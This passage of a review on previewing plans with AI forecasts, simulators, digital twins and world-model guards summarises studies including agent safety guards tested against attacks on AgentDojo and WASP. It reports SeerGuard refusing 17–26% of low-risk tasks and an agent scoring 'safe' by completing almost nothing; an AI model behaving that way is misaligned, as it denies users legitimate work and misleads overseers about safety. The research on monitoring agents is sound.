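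These figures probably understate how much the models know about drugs, because a trial's description often hints at the treatment even when the drug is hidden. A language model could identify the hidden drug's class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Swapping the two groups reversed the sign of Sonnet 5's prediction in 86% of cases, which shows that it used the information. However, a model may have read a trial's results during training. Koyun checked this with 217 comparisons from trials that finished after the training cutoff of an older model, Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's interventional skill on these comparisons was 0.01, but the uncertainty was too large to show whether memory had helped it on other trials.

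The hospital's manager could run a similar check by asking an assessor to predict Monday's calls twice, once with the merger plan in the prompt and once with only a description of the hospital and the words "a software change". If the two forecasts are nearly the same, the assessor is making little use of the plan.

### Forecasts of real experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Nature, 2026), collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 Americans and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate people's answers with and without each intervention and took the difference as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was still high for studies that were not public before the model's training cutoff,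 so memorization can't explain all of the correlation.

However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. The correlation was also lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, although pooled expert forecasts did about equally well on these. An approver could use such forecasts to decide which of several messages to try first, but the overestimates would make many messages look more worthwhile than they are.

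Vivalt asked newer models to forecast effect sizes directly. The models read the descriptions that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised experiments. Vivalt compared the forecasts with results first published in 2026, after the models' cutoff dates. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt could test the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on only 862 questions from 21 papers, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be an error of 0.8 points.

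That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the effects were small to begin with. Mean squared error gives a better idea of what the model added:

| Forecast | Mean squared error, 21 papers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's error was just over half that of a forecast of no effect. Vivalt also predicted the result of each study in an older collection of development programmes from other studies of the same programme. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, but this is only a loose comparison because the programmes and outcomes were different.

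Large errors on a few papers account for much of Astra's total error. Leaving out any one of the 21 papers still gives a mean squared error between 0.018 and 0.022, so the overall result doesn't depend on a single study. For an approver, this means a forecast will usually be close but occasionally far off, and 21 papers are too few to estimate how often.

Each of the six models gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of them it did so 75–83% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the range was wider. A manager who receives a forecast with an unusually wide range therefore has a reason to run a pilot first.

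The sample probably favours the models. Vivalt chose studies with detailed descriptions and kept only the questions that a published result answered closely enough. Models tended to forecast results more accurately when study descriptions were longer, although this varied between models. Quickly written plans may be harder to forecast than experiments that economists spent months designing.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

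When there is no real experiment to compare against, people often test a simulation by checking whether its answers resemble those of real people, which can be misleading. In an invented example, average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 without a message and 62 with it, so the message raises support by 2 points. A simulation that gives 50 and 52 gets this effect exactly right, although both figures are 10 points too low. Another simulation gives 59 and 64, which are both within two points of the true figures, but it overestimates the effect as 5 points.

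Language models can predict individual answers almost as well as standard regressions and still estimate an intervention's effects much less accurately. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this in data from a real experiment on climate messages. They had three small language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries. The models' errors on individual answers averaged 24–26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23–24 for the regressions. Their estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

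The prompt that produced the most realistic individual answers increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the predicted effects was only 0.10.

This doesn't contradict Ashokkumar and colleagues, who compared predicted effects with real ones, but it means an approver shouldn't trust a simulated effect just because the simulated patients sound real.

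### Laboratory science and machine learning

Models did much worse at predicting the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 405 prediction tasks based on studies published after March 2025. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14–26% right, and human experts got about 20%.

The experts' answers were still more useful because the experts could tell which ones were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of their confidence. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments on the experts' advice, but it could not tell which of the models' predictions to rely on.

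Vivalt found much better calibration, but used newer models, studied a different subject and asked about uncertainty in a different way. Any of these could explain the difference. Until someone tests them separately, an approver should check a model's calibration on the kind of plan under review.

Machine learning experiments are an intermediate case. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds. Five models then predicted each new score from the existing code, its score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the score change in 82% of cases, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance with the results (R² = 0.49). Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for classifying toxic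 comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But an approver has only the prediction and needs to know what result to expect. In a straight-line fit of predicted against actual changes, dividing R² by the slope gives the slope for estimating actual changes from predicted ones. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8, so when it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6–0.7 for the other four models. For an approver, all five models' predictions were therefore too large on average, as GPT-4's were for the survey experiments.

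The models' predictions were no more optimistic for their own ideas than for those of other models. This is somewhat reassuring when the same model both writes and assesses a plan.

### Editing a saved game

For *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited saved games of Freeciv and ran them forward, as Lee and colleagues did for ForecastBench-Sim. They compared each edited game, for example one with more money in a civilisation's treasury, with an unedited one. They also ran the unedited game a second time to see how much the result varies by chance, and ran a copy with a placebo edit that should make almost no difference.

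A language model reads a report on the game and forecasts the same quantities with and without the edit. The difference between its two forecasts is the predicted effect. The benchmark's score for size is

1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the real effects)

where both sums ignore signs. If an edit raises a civilisation's score by 10 points and the model predicts 25, the result is 1 − 15/10, or −0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of no effect always scores 0.

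In the main setting, 10 of the 11 models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but all 11 scored below zero on predicting their size. The table shows four of the strongest models and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had software tools and a manual on how the game works. The direction score is the share of the distance between chance and the best achievable score that a model covered.

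| Model | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effects | Size of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 17% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 25% | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 35% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 30% | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 63% | 0.13 |

Models that were good at ordinary forecasting were not reliably good at predicting the effects of interventions. Of the 11 models, GLM-5.3 ranked first at predicting how an unedited game would continue, eighth at predicting the direction of effects, and second at predicting their size.

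The main problem was over-reaction. Depending on the model, 17–35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the size of the real effect. Models also changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. Chance differences between two runs of the game limit how high any forecaster can score. They can't explain a negative score, because a model could always get zero by predicting no effect.

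An assessor with this fault might correctly predict that the merger in the hospital's plan would increase calls, but also predict a large increase from changing the font of the appointment letters. The manager could test for this by adding a few trivial changes to the plan and seeing how much the forecast moves.

Lee and colleagues did not see this fault in a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.5. When they added a condition that changed nothing in the game, the model's Brier score stayed almost the same (0.165 with the condition and 0.169 without it). They tested only one model, so the result shows only that conditional questions don't always cause over-reaction.

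The forecasts were also generally less accurate for more distant events. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is better than the models' averages at 150 and 210 turns. For quantities such as the number of cities, the average error was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30.

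### Why the results differ

Familiarity is the best-supported explanation. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested it with records of 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models. Claude Opus 5's ranking of untried changes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real ranking when the model had no records, and 0.77 when it had records of earlier experiments from the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

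Experience improved predictions more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, raising a model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort increased it to 0.89. Much of what the models lacked was knowledge of how the particular world works. The Freeciv results fit this explanation, since the manual and tools raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on size from well below zero to above zero.

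Similar cases can also mislead. In one setting that Wang and colleagues studied, the standard training recipe already used a method called Muon. Changes involving Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple formula that averages similar cases predicted that a change involving Muon would improve the results in this setting too. It made them worse, and Opus 5 predicted the result almost exactly without any records. If the hospital's manager gives an assessor records of other database mergers, she should therefore include what systems those hospitals had before merging their databases.

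The time horizon is a weaker explanation so far. ForecastBench-Sim shows that ordinary forecasts get less accurate over longer periods, but a predicted effect is the difference between two forecasts. If an assessor overestimates next year's calls by 1,000 both with and without the merger, the predicted effect is still right. The main results for real experiments don't separate early effects from late ones, so they can't show how quickly forecasts of effects get worse.

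Some direct evidence suggests that models do worse when an effect depends on several steps. Li and Ji compared what people think about climate change with what they do about it. Belief and action had a correlation of only 0.11 among the real participants. In the simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that had the model reason from values to behaviour. Reversing a message's argument generally reduced the predicted effects on attitudes, as it should, but changed the predicted effects on action in no consistent direction. The models seem to have inferred behaviour from attitudes, which in reality are poor predictors of it. All three models are old and small, so newer ones may do better. For the hospital, the equivalent mistake would be to predict correctly that patients will dislike their new appointments, and then assume that most of them will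 phone to complain.

Another possible explanation is that the economics experiments average over many people, while CivWorldBench compares single runs of a game. One person's bad luck hardly changes an average over thousands, but one lost battle can change the rest of a game. This explanation comes from comparing separate studies, none of which tested it. If it is right, forecasts for a plan that a hospital will carry out only once will be less accurate than Vivalt's results suggest.

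## Simulations and digital twins

Besides using forecasts, the hospital's manager can preview parts of the plan with a dry run, a copy of the real system, a simulator or a digital twin. These reveal different problems, and none shows everything that will happen on Monday.

### Four ways to preview the hospital plan

A dry run lists the changes a plan would make without making them. If a plan removes duplicate patient records from two databases, for example, software could compare the databases and list every record it would delete. A clerk could check a hundred entries and might find that two women with the same name and date of birth, who live in different towns, were mistaken for one patient. But the list contains only what the software's designers chose to report, so it may show a deleted record without showing the allergy note that would be lost with it.

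Staff can test the deletions on a copy of the real system. They restore last night's backup to a separate server, merge the databases there, and compare the result with the originals. Because the copy follows the same deletion rules, the allergy note disappears from it, and comparing the notes will reveal the loss. Staff must disconnect the messaging service first, or the test will send messages to real patients. The test therefore can't show how patients would react to Sunday's messages.

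A simulator built from known rules calculates what would happen. The earlier phone queue, with a desk that answers 60 calls an hour, is a simple one. The manager can use it to see how many extra staff would keep the phones from jamming. However, she has to supply the number of callers herself, and the simulator omits patients who come in person unless someone thought to include them. (Other simulators learn their rules from data.)

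A digital twin simulates one real system and stays up to date with data from it. The hospital's twin would take in current bookings, staff rotas and phone traffic. On Friday it might predict that, with two receptionists ill, the desk will answer only 40 calls an hour on Monday. But the hospital has never rescheduled all its patients at once, so the twin has no data on how many of them would call.

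### Verification, validation and fidelity

Verification checks whether a simulator does what its designers specified, for example whether a simulated reception desk answers 60 calls an hour. Validation checks whether the simulator's results match the real system closely enough for a particular use. If real receptionists answer only 45 calls an hour, the simulator can pass verification and fail validation.

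Fidelity is how realistically a simulation represents the system. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) divides fidelity into completeness (whether all the relevant parts are included), resolution (whether they are detailed enough) and plausibility (whether anything violates a physical law or behaves unrealistically). It uses "accuracy" for how closely the simulation matches real data. The fidelity gap is the difference between what the simulation shows and what the real system does.

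### How small errors accumulate

In a rollout, each simulated step starts from the state that the last one predicted, so errors can build up. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Suppose the simulator's prediction for each next state is off by at most *e* on this measure. After *t* steps, its distribution over possible states is off by at most *t* × *e*. If each step's outcome gets a score from 0 to 1, the expected score at that point is off by at most the same amount. Adding this up over *H* steps, starting from a correct first state, gives

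0 + *e* + 2*e* + … + (*H* − 1)*e* = *H*(*H* − 1)*e* / 2

With *e* = 0.001 and *H* = 50 steps, the expected totals differ by at most about 1.2 out of 50. With 100 steps, they can differ by up to about 5 out of 100, so doubling the length of the plan roughly quadruples the possible error.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove this limit and derive a tighter one, *H* − (1 − (1 − *e*)^*H*) / *e*. An example adapted from their worst case reaches the tighter limit. Suppose the hospital's phone system never fails, but the simulator gives it a 0.1% chance of breaking down permanently after each hour. Over 50 hours, the simulator predicts an average of 48.8 working hours instead of 50. The two formulas nearly agree here but diverge as *e* grows. With *e* = 0.05, the simple formula gives a maximum error of 61 hours, more than the 50 hours possible,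 while the tighter one gives about 32. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how developers train simulators, since a better proof can't remove the dependence on the number of steps.

These results assume that the simulation and the real system start in the same state, follow the same plan and use the same scores. They also assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the error stays below *e* in every state the plan could reach. This last condition is the hardest to check because validation covers only observed states.

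Even with a small average error, the simulated probability of any event can be off by almost 5 percentage points by the 50th step. So even if a simulator meets all these conditions and never shows a disaster, the real risk of one could be nearly 5%.

### Where the fidelity gap comes from

Some simulators omit part of the physics or use wrong values for physical quantities. *Physical AI* (2026) lists overshooting, slipping and jamming as typical symptoms in robots. It recommends sending identical commands to the simulated and the real robot and comparing their responses. It also describes simulators that count an attempt as successful when it would fail in reality. A hospital simulator would make this mistake if it counted patients as informed once their messages had been sent.

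Stale data make a simulation differ from the real system even when its rules are right. He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI-RAN*, propose AI agents that test changes to a mobile phone network in a digital twin before making them. They warn that the twin can drift from the live network. If it drifts too far, the agents stop using it and fall back on conservative limits. The hospital has a simpler version of this problem, because a copy made on Thursday night lacks Friday's bookings.

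A twin is harder to check under untested conditions because, as with forecasts, people can compare its predictions only with the outcome of the option that someone actually took. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) assumes that if the twin's error for that option is at most ε, its error for another option is at most ε + δ, where δ is an "extrapolation penalty". The penalty is probably small between two doses of the same drug and larger between a drug and surgery. Nobody can measure it for an option that has never been tried, so a twin that predicts a company's normal operations well may still be wrong about its operations after a merger.

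Other actors also respond to the plan. On a phone network, for example, one automatic controller may undo another's changes. Language models can simulate patients, but they tend to overestimate how strongly people react.

### Comparing simulated and real results

Robots can repeat a task many times, which makes the gap easier to measure. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with real robots, using 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. Five AI models each controlled a robot in nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the objects and the wording of the instructions, and ranked the models by success under each kind of change.

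The table shows how well each simulator's ranking matched the real one. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the models perfectly when the wording changed, but its ranking was useless when the appearance changed. A simulator validated for one kind of question may therefore fail on another. REALM was the only simulator to show correctly which kinds of change did the most damage, which would help an assessor looking for a plan's weak points.

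These correlations are rough. With only five models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers a perfect score to 0.9, and each real-world ranking is based on about 45 runs per model. The simulators were better at identifying the best model than the averages suggest. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked the best real-world performer first for three of the four kinds of change, although it was the same model each time.

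Simulated success rates can be biased even when they correlate almost perfectly with real ones. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed a robot's workspace in simulation and tested three models on two tasks. The correlations between simulated and real success rates were 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulation never ranked two models in the wrong order. But simulated success was 7–14 percentage points too low in all but one case. This wouldn't matter to an approver choosing between two plans, but one who requires 90% success would reject some plans that meet the requirement.

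*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) corrects such a bias by repeating a random selection of the simulated cases on a real robot. In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated cases. In the 50 cases that also have a real trial, it succeeds in 72% of the simulations and 80% of the real trials. Adding the 8-point difference to 70% gives a corrected estimate of 78%. This works for tasks that a robot can repeat, but not for a one-off plan like the hospital's merger.

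### The digital twin of UK airspace

Keane and colleagues describe what it would take to show that a digital twin is good enough. Their twin represents the airspace that London's area control centre manages, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. The air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built it to train and test AI air traffic controllers, using records of more than 20 million flights.

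They are preparing an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to evidence and states its assumptions. The main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. Eleven narrower claims support it, in four groups:

- The input data, such as radar tracks and controllers' instructions, represent the real airspace.
- The virtual airspace represents those data correctly and can replay past flights.
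- The software that predicts flight paths matches the replays.
- AI controllers can exchange information with the twin without errors, and people can assess their performance and plans.

This structure helps locate errors. If the twin replays a past flight correctly but predicts its path badly, the fault is probably in the prediction software.

Keane and colleagues compared simulated Boeing 737-800 descents with real ones kept out of the training data. The cumulative distributions of the time to reach the bottom of the descent differed by at most 0.158, so if half of the real aircraft finished within a certain time, between 34% and 66% of the simulated ones would have. Making the distributions match would require shifting the simulated times by an average of 32 seconds.

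Total variation distance is always at least as large as this gap. The figure covers a whole descent, so it can't replace *e* in the formula for a single step, but it suggests that an error as low as 0.001 is very hard to achieve.

The team has no fixed threshold for these descent results and for now judges them by whether the distributions look similar and whether the results improve on its earlier models. That makes it hard to say when the twin is accurate enough, and Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that it is. The case also does not cover safety. The twin can't represent holding patterns or conditional instructions, and it treats an instruction to exceed a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. It is also unclear whether anyone can validate the twin separately from the AI controllers, because the combination may behave in ways that neither shows alone.

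### Checking an AI system's plans in simulation

Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, tested a system that checks AI-generated plans for sorting surgical instruments. A language model interprets an operator's request. The system then generates three candidate plans and simulates them on four robot lines. It rejects plans that break fixed requirements, such as a minimum output, and shows the operator the best remaining plan. Ko and Lin call the simulation a digital twin, but they tested the system only on virtual lines and did not compare the simulation with physical ones.

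In one test, the operator asked for at least 120 instruments an hour on every line. All three plans fell short in the simulation, so the system correctly recommended none of them. Overall, it behaved as intended in 18 of 28 cases.

One of the failures shows a limit of simulation that better physics would not remove. The operator asked the system to prioritize instruments other than scissors, but the system translated this as "first come, first served". The simulation then followed the wrong rule exactly, so it reported no deviation. The system eventually rejected the plan, but only because the plan's output was too low.

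NASA has used a digital twin to check AI-generated plans before carrying them out. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars from orbital images. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers ran the commands through a twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover then drove 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second.

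According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers also adjusted the route using ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen, which gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. Two successful drives are too few to estimate reliably how often the twin would miss a hazard, but the photographs show that it is useful to check a plan against information the planner did not have.

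### Why repeated checks on one simulator are not independent

Ko and Lin warn that several checks can accept the same error if they all rely on a biased simulation. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss 0.1%. But suppose all three use the same simulator, and it omits the mechanism that causes the harm in 5% of those plans. Every check will pass that 5%, so together they miss just over 5% of harmful plans, about 50 times as many as the approver might expect. A fourth check on the same simulator would barely help. Running each plan a thousand times would reduce the effect of chance but not the bias.

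A physical test can help even if it is much less sensitive than the simulator, as long as its mistakes have different causes. If the simulator misses 5% of harmful plans and a small trial misses 30% for unrelated reasons, using both reduces the share missed to 1.5%.

For the hospital, such a trial could mean rescheduling 200 patients at one clinic. The manager would have to approve this smaller plan first, since it affects real people. If 16 of the 200 patients (8%) phone the day after the message, and the full plan reschedules 6,000, the same share would mean 480 calls. That is 60 an hour over an eight-hour day, which is the desk's entire capacity before any ordinary calls. The desk would cope easily with 16 calls, so the trial alone would make the full plan look safe. Because the trial is so small, the true share could easily be 5% or 12%, so she should also run the phone simulator with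 300 and 720 calls.

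## Learned world models as predictors of an agent's actions

Most of the simulators described so far follow rules that people wrote. A learned world model infers the rules from examples of actions and their results, so it can simulate a website or an office program that nobody has described formally. An agent can consult it before every action, and developers have begun to use these models as automatic safety checks.

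### What the model predicts

Let oₜ be what the agent observes at step t, such as a screen or a database's reply, and let aₜ be the action it proposes. The history so far is

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

and the world model estimates

P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of each possible next observation. Repeating the calculation on the model's own predictions produces a rollout.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a prediction may be uncertain. The environment may be random, or the model may have seen too few similar cases. More data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. The paper also warns that a model may keep only the information its training task requires. For example, a model trained to count duplicate patient records could ignore allergy notes and still count perfectly.

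The formula describes a conditional forecast, so hidden factors can bias a world model's predictions too. If clerks have always checked the paper file before deleting a record, a model trained on their logs will predict that deletions are harmless, even for an agent that deletes records without checking.

### From games to terminals

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained agents on sequences of events generated by a learned model. Later systems extended the idea to many control tasks. MuZero showed that a model can support good planning without reproducing what the agent would see. Such a model is efficient but hard to check for side effects.

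Language models made it possible to predict results in words. WebDreamer uses one to describe what would happen after each action an agent might take on a web page. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate an agent's tools, so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without touching real accounts. Code World Model (2025) predicts what a program will do when it runs.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven environments with one model, including terminals, websites, Android phones and software engineering. Its developers first trained it on how states change, then on examples of reasoning about the next state, and finally with rewards for faithful simulation. They report that it outperforms existing frontier models.

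*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models and people on yes-or-no questions about the phone screen that would follow an action. The paper's own model answered 76.2% correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. Random guessing would get 50%.

### How a predictive guard works

A predictive guard uses a world model to check each action before the agent takes it. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why looking at the action alone may not be enough. An agent upgrades a computer's main copy of Python to get a project running. This works, but it breaks other services that need the old version.

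Applied to the hospital's merger, their guard, SafePred, would work like this:

1. The agent proposes to delete the second of a patient's two records.
2. The world model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the plan, the recent steps and a set of safety rules. It predicts that the record will disappear and that the allergy note linked to it will be lost.
3. The same model lists any safety rules that this would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
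4. If the score is low enough, the deletion goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and revises its action and plan, perhaps by moving the note first. The guard then checks the new action, and it gives up after a set number of attempts.

SafePred uses a single prompt for prediction and judgement. If the model has not learned that deleting a record also deletes its notes, both will be wrong.

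### SafePred, SeerGuard and JANUS

The three guards differ in how far ahead they predict. SeerGuard screens the user's request and then predicts the next phone screen after each proposed action. SafePred adds a general estimate of the action's long-term effects, but doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable. The guard in *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) summarises everything the agent will probably do next, and a second call to the same model judges whether those actions are safe.

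In the table, "harm" means broken safety rules for SafePred, completed high-risk tasks for SeerGuard, and successful attacks or other unsafe behaviour for JANUS.

| | SafePred (February 2026) | SeerGuard (July 2026) | JANUS (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Next screen and long-term effects | Next screen | Summary of the remaining steps |
| Training | None for the main version | 148,000 examples | 75,180 simulated examples |
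| Benchmarks | OS-Harm, WASP | MobileSafetyBench | AgentDojo, Agent-SafetyBench, AgentLAB, LPS-Bench |
| Harm without the guard | 13% and 45% | 37–46% | 17–84% |
| Harm with the guard | 1% and 2% | 13–16% | 5–9% |
| False alarms | 4.5% of safe steps | 17–26% of low-risk tasks refused | Not measured directly |

These figures can't rank the guards, because the agents and tests were different. They do show that all three reduced harm considerably.

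Yu and colleagues mainly report scores that combine harmful completions with unnecessary refusals, so SeerGuard's false alarms are easy to overlook. The table shows the separate rates, calculated from those scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks completed from 46% to 16%, but raised refusals of low-risk tasks from zero to 26%. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If 20 of 1,000 tasks were harmful, as in the earlier invented example, only 6–7% of refusals would be for harmful tasks.

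SafePred's 4.5% false-alarm rate applies to each step, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a task. If false alarms were independent, about 60% of harmless 20-step tasks would have at least one. But a false alarm does less damage in SafePred than in SeerGuard, because SafePred has the agent revise its action, while SeerGuard ends the task. Task success rose with SafePred, from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63% to 98% on WASP, but the average task took about three times as long.

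The only evidence on JANUS's false alarms comes from AgentDojo, where agents completed 68% of 97 harmless tasks both with and without the guard. That is encouraging, but the results on the other three benchmarks cover only harm, so a guard that blocked everything would get a perfect score on them. The largest improvement, from 84% to 7.5%, was on one of those three benchmarks.

### Does looking ahead make the difference?

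Chen and colleagues' tests of SafePred provide little evidence on delayed harm, although addressing such harm is the system's main purpose. Without a guard, the agent broke a safety rule in only three of the 44 tasks they selected for long-term risk. SafePred prevented all three violations. A general safety prompt did too, but with that prompt the agent completed only one of the 44 tasks.

Xiong and colleagues tested the value of prediction more directly. On average across three benchmarks, 12.3% of attacks succeeded when their model judged each step without a summary of the future, 7.2% when it used its own predicted summary, and 5.2% when it used a summary of what really happened next. Perfect prediction would therefore have lowered the 7.2% rate by only about two percentage points. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

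The guard was also much weaker early in a task, with an average rate of 28% when it had only the first quarter of a run. An approver has to decide before the first step, although a written plan at least lists the intended actions.

*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) tested agents that simulated a whole plan before carrying it out, which is closer to the approver's situation. It compared them with an ordinary agent that chose each step after seeing the last result, using 24 tasks that required several tools. All of the simulating agents' tool calls succeeded, compared with 78% of the ordinary agent's. But the simulating agents scored only 31–39% on fulfilling the task, while the ordinary agent scored 47%. The simulating agents could not revise their plans during execution, so they could not respond when a real result differed from the simulated one. An approver who insists that an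 agent follow the approved plan exactly may face the same trade-off.

### Accurate predictions that agents don't use well

A prediction can be accurate and still not help, because the agent may not ask for it or may misunderstand it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) separated these problems from prediction error by letting nine AI models try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. The tests covered four kinds of game and robot task.

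Most of the nine models did not use the simulator consistently. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and use ranged from 7% for a small Qwen model to nearly 100% for Llama 4 Maverick. Average success fell by 4–8 percentage points for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by 1–2 points for two. Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator most, had the largest drop, from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate made the results even worse.

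Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Several models used it in fewer than 1% of these cases. Across the whole study, they reported a misuse rate of about 15% for simulated results. Some agents kept simulating without making progress, while others simulated only the answer they already favoured and treated a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing them, which would also be sensible for an approver.

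All nine models are now old, but *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. When agents could choose whether to consult a world model, their safety scores on digital office tasks changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. When a guard checked the actions and could block them, the scores rose by 3–10 points. But on household tasks, that guard increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one of the four models.

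Zhao and colleagues then replaced the guard's predictions with useless or reversed ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the office tasks.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

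The safety score was highest when the predictions were reversed, but the agent completed very little. An agent that does almost nothing rarely breaks a rule, so a higher safety score alone does not show that a guard predicted anything correctly. Evaluations of a guard should also measure task completion and include a version with meaningless predictions as a control.

Perhaps more surprisingly, running an action in a sandbox, an isolated copy that shows what the action really does, made the agent no safer than predictions did. Each test covered a single action, and the agent could still break a rule later. The accurate summaries in the JANUS experiment did help, perhaps because they covered all the remaining steps and the model had learned to use such summaries.

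The predictions were also unreliable. On recorded runs, several models missed many more risks beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed. This can happen because most steps are harmless. If five of 100 steps are risky, a model that calls every step safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. An approver should therefore check what share of risky steps a guard catches.

### When causal structure helps

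Most learned world models treat an action as one more input. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested whether it helps to give a model one rule for each variable and have it learn which variables affect which. In such a model, an action sets a variable to a value, and the effects spread through the other rules. The rules resemble Reiter's successor state axioms, except that the model learns them from data.

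The tests used seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables, whose true rules Madapathi knew. A planner simulated six possible actions for three steps each, discarded any that looked unsafe, and took no action if none remained. Madapathi measured safety as

(*v* − *v*₀) / (*v*₁ − *v*₀)

where *v* is the share of episodes in which the planner caused a violation, *v*₀ is the share for a planner that knows the true rules, and *v*₁ is the share for one that assumes actions change nothing. If these are 15%, 10% and 30%, for example, the score is 0.25. Lower is better.

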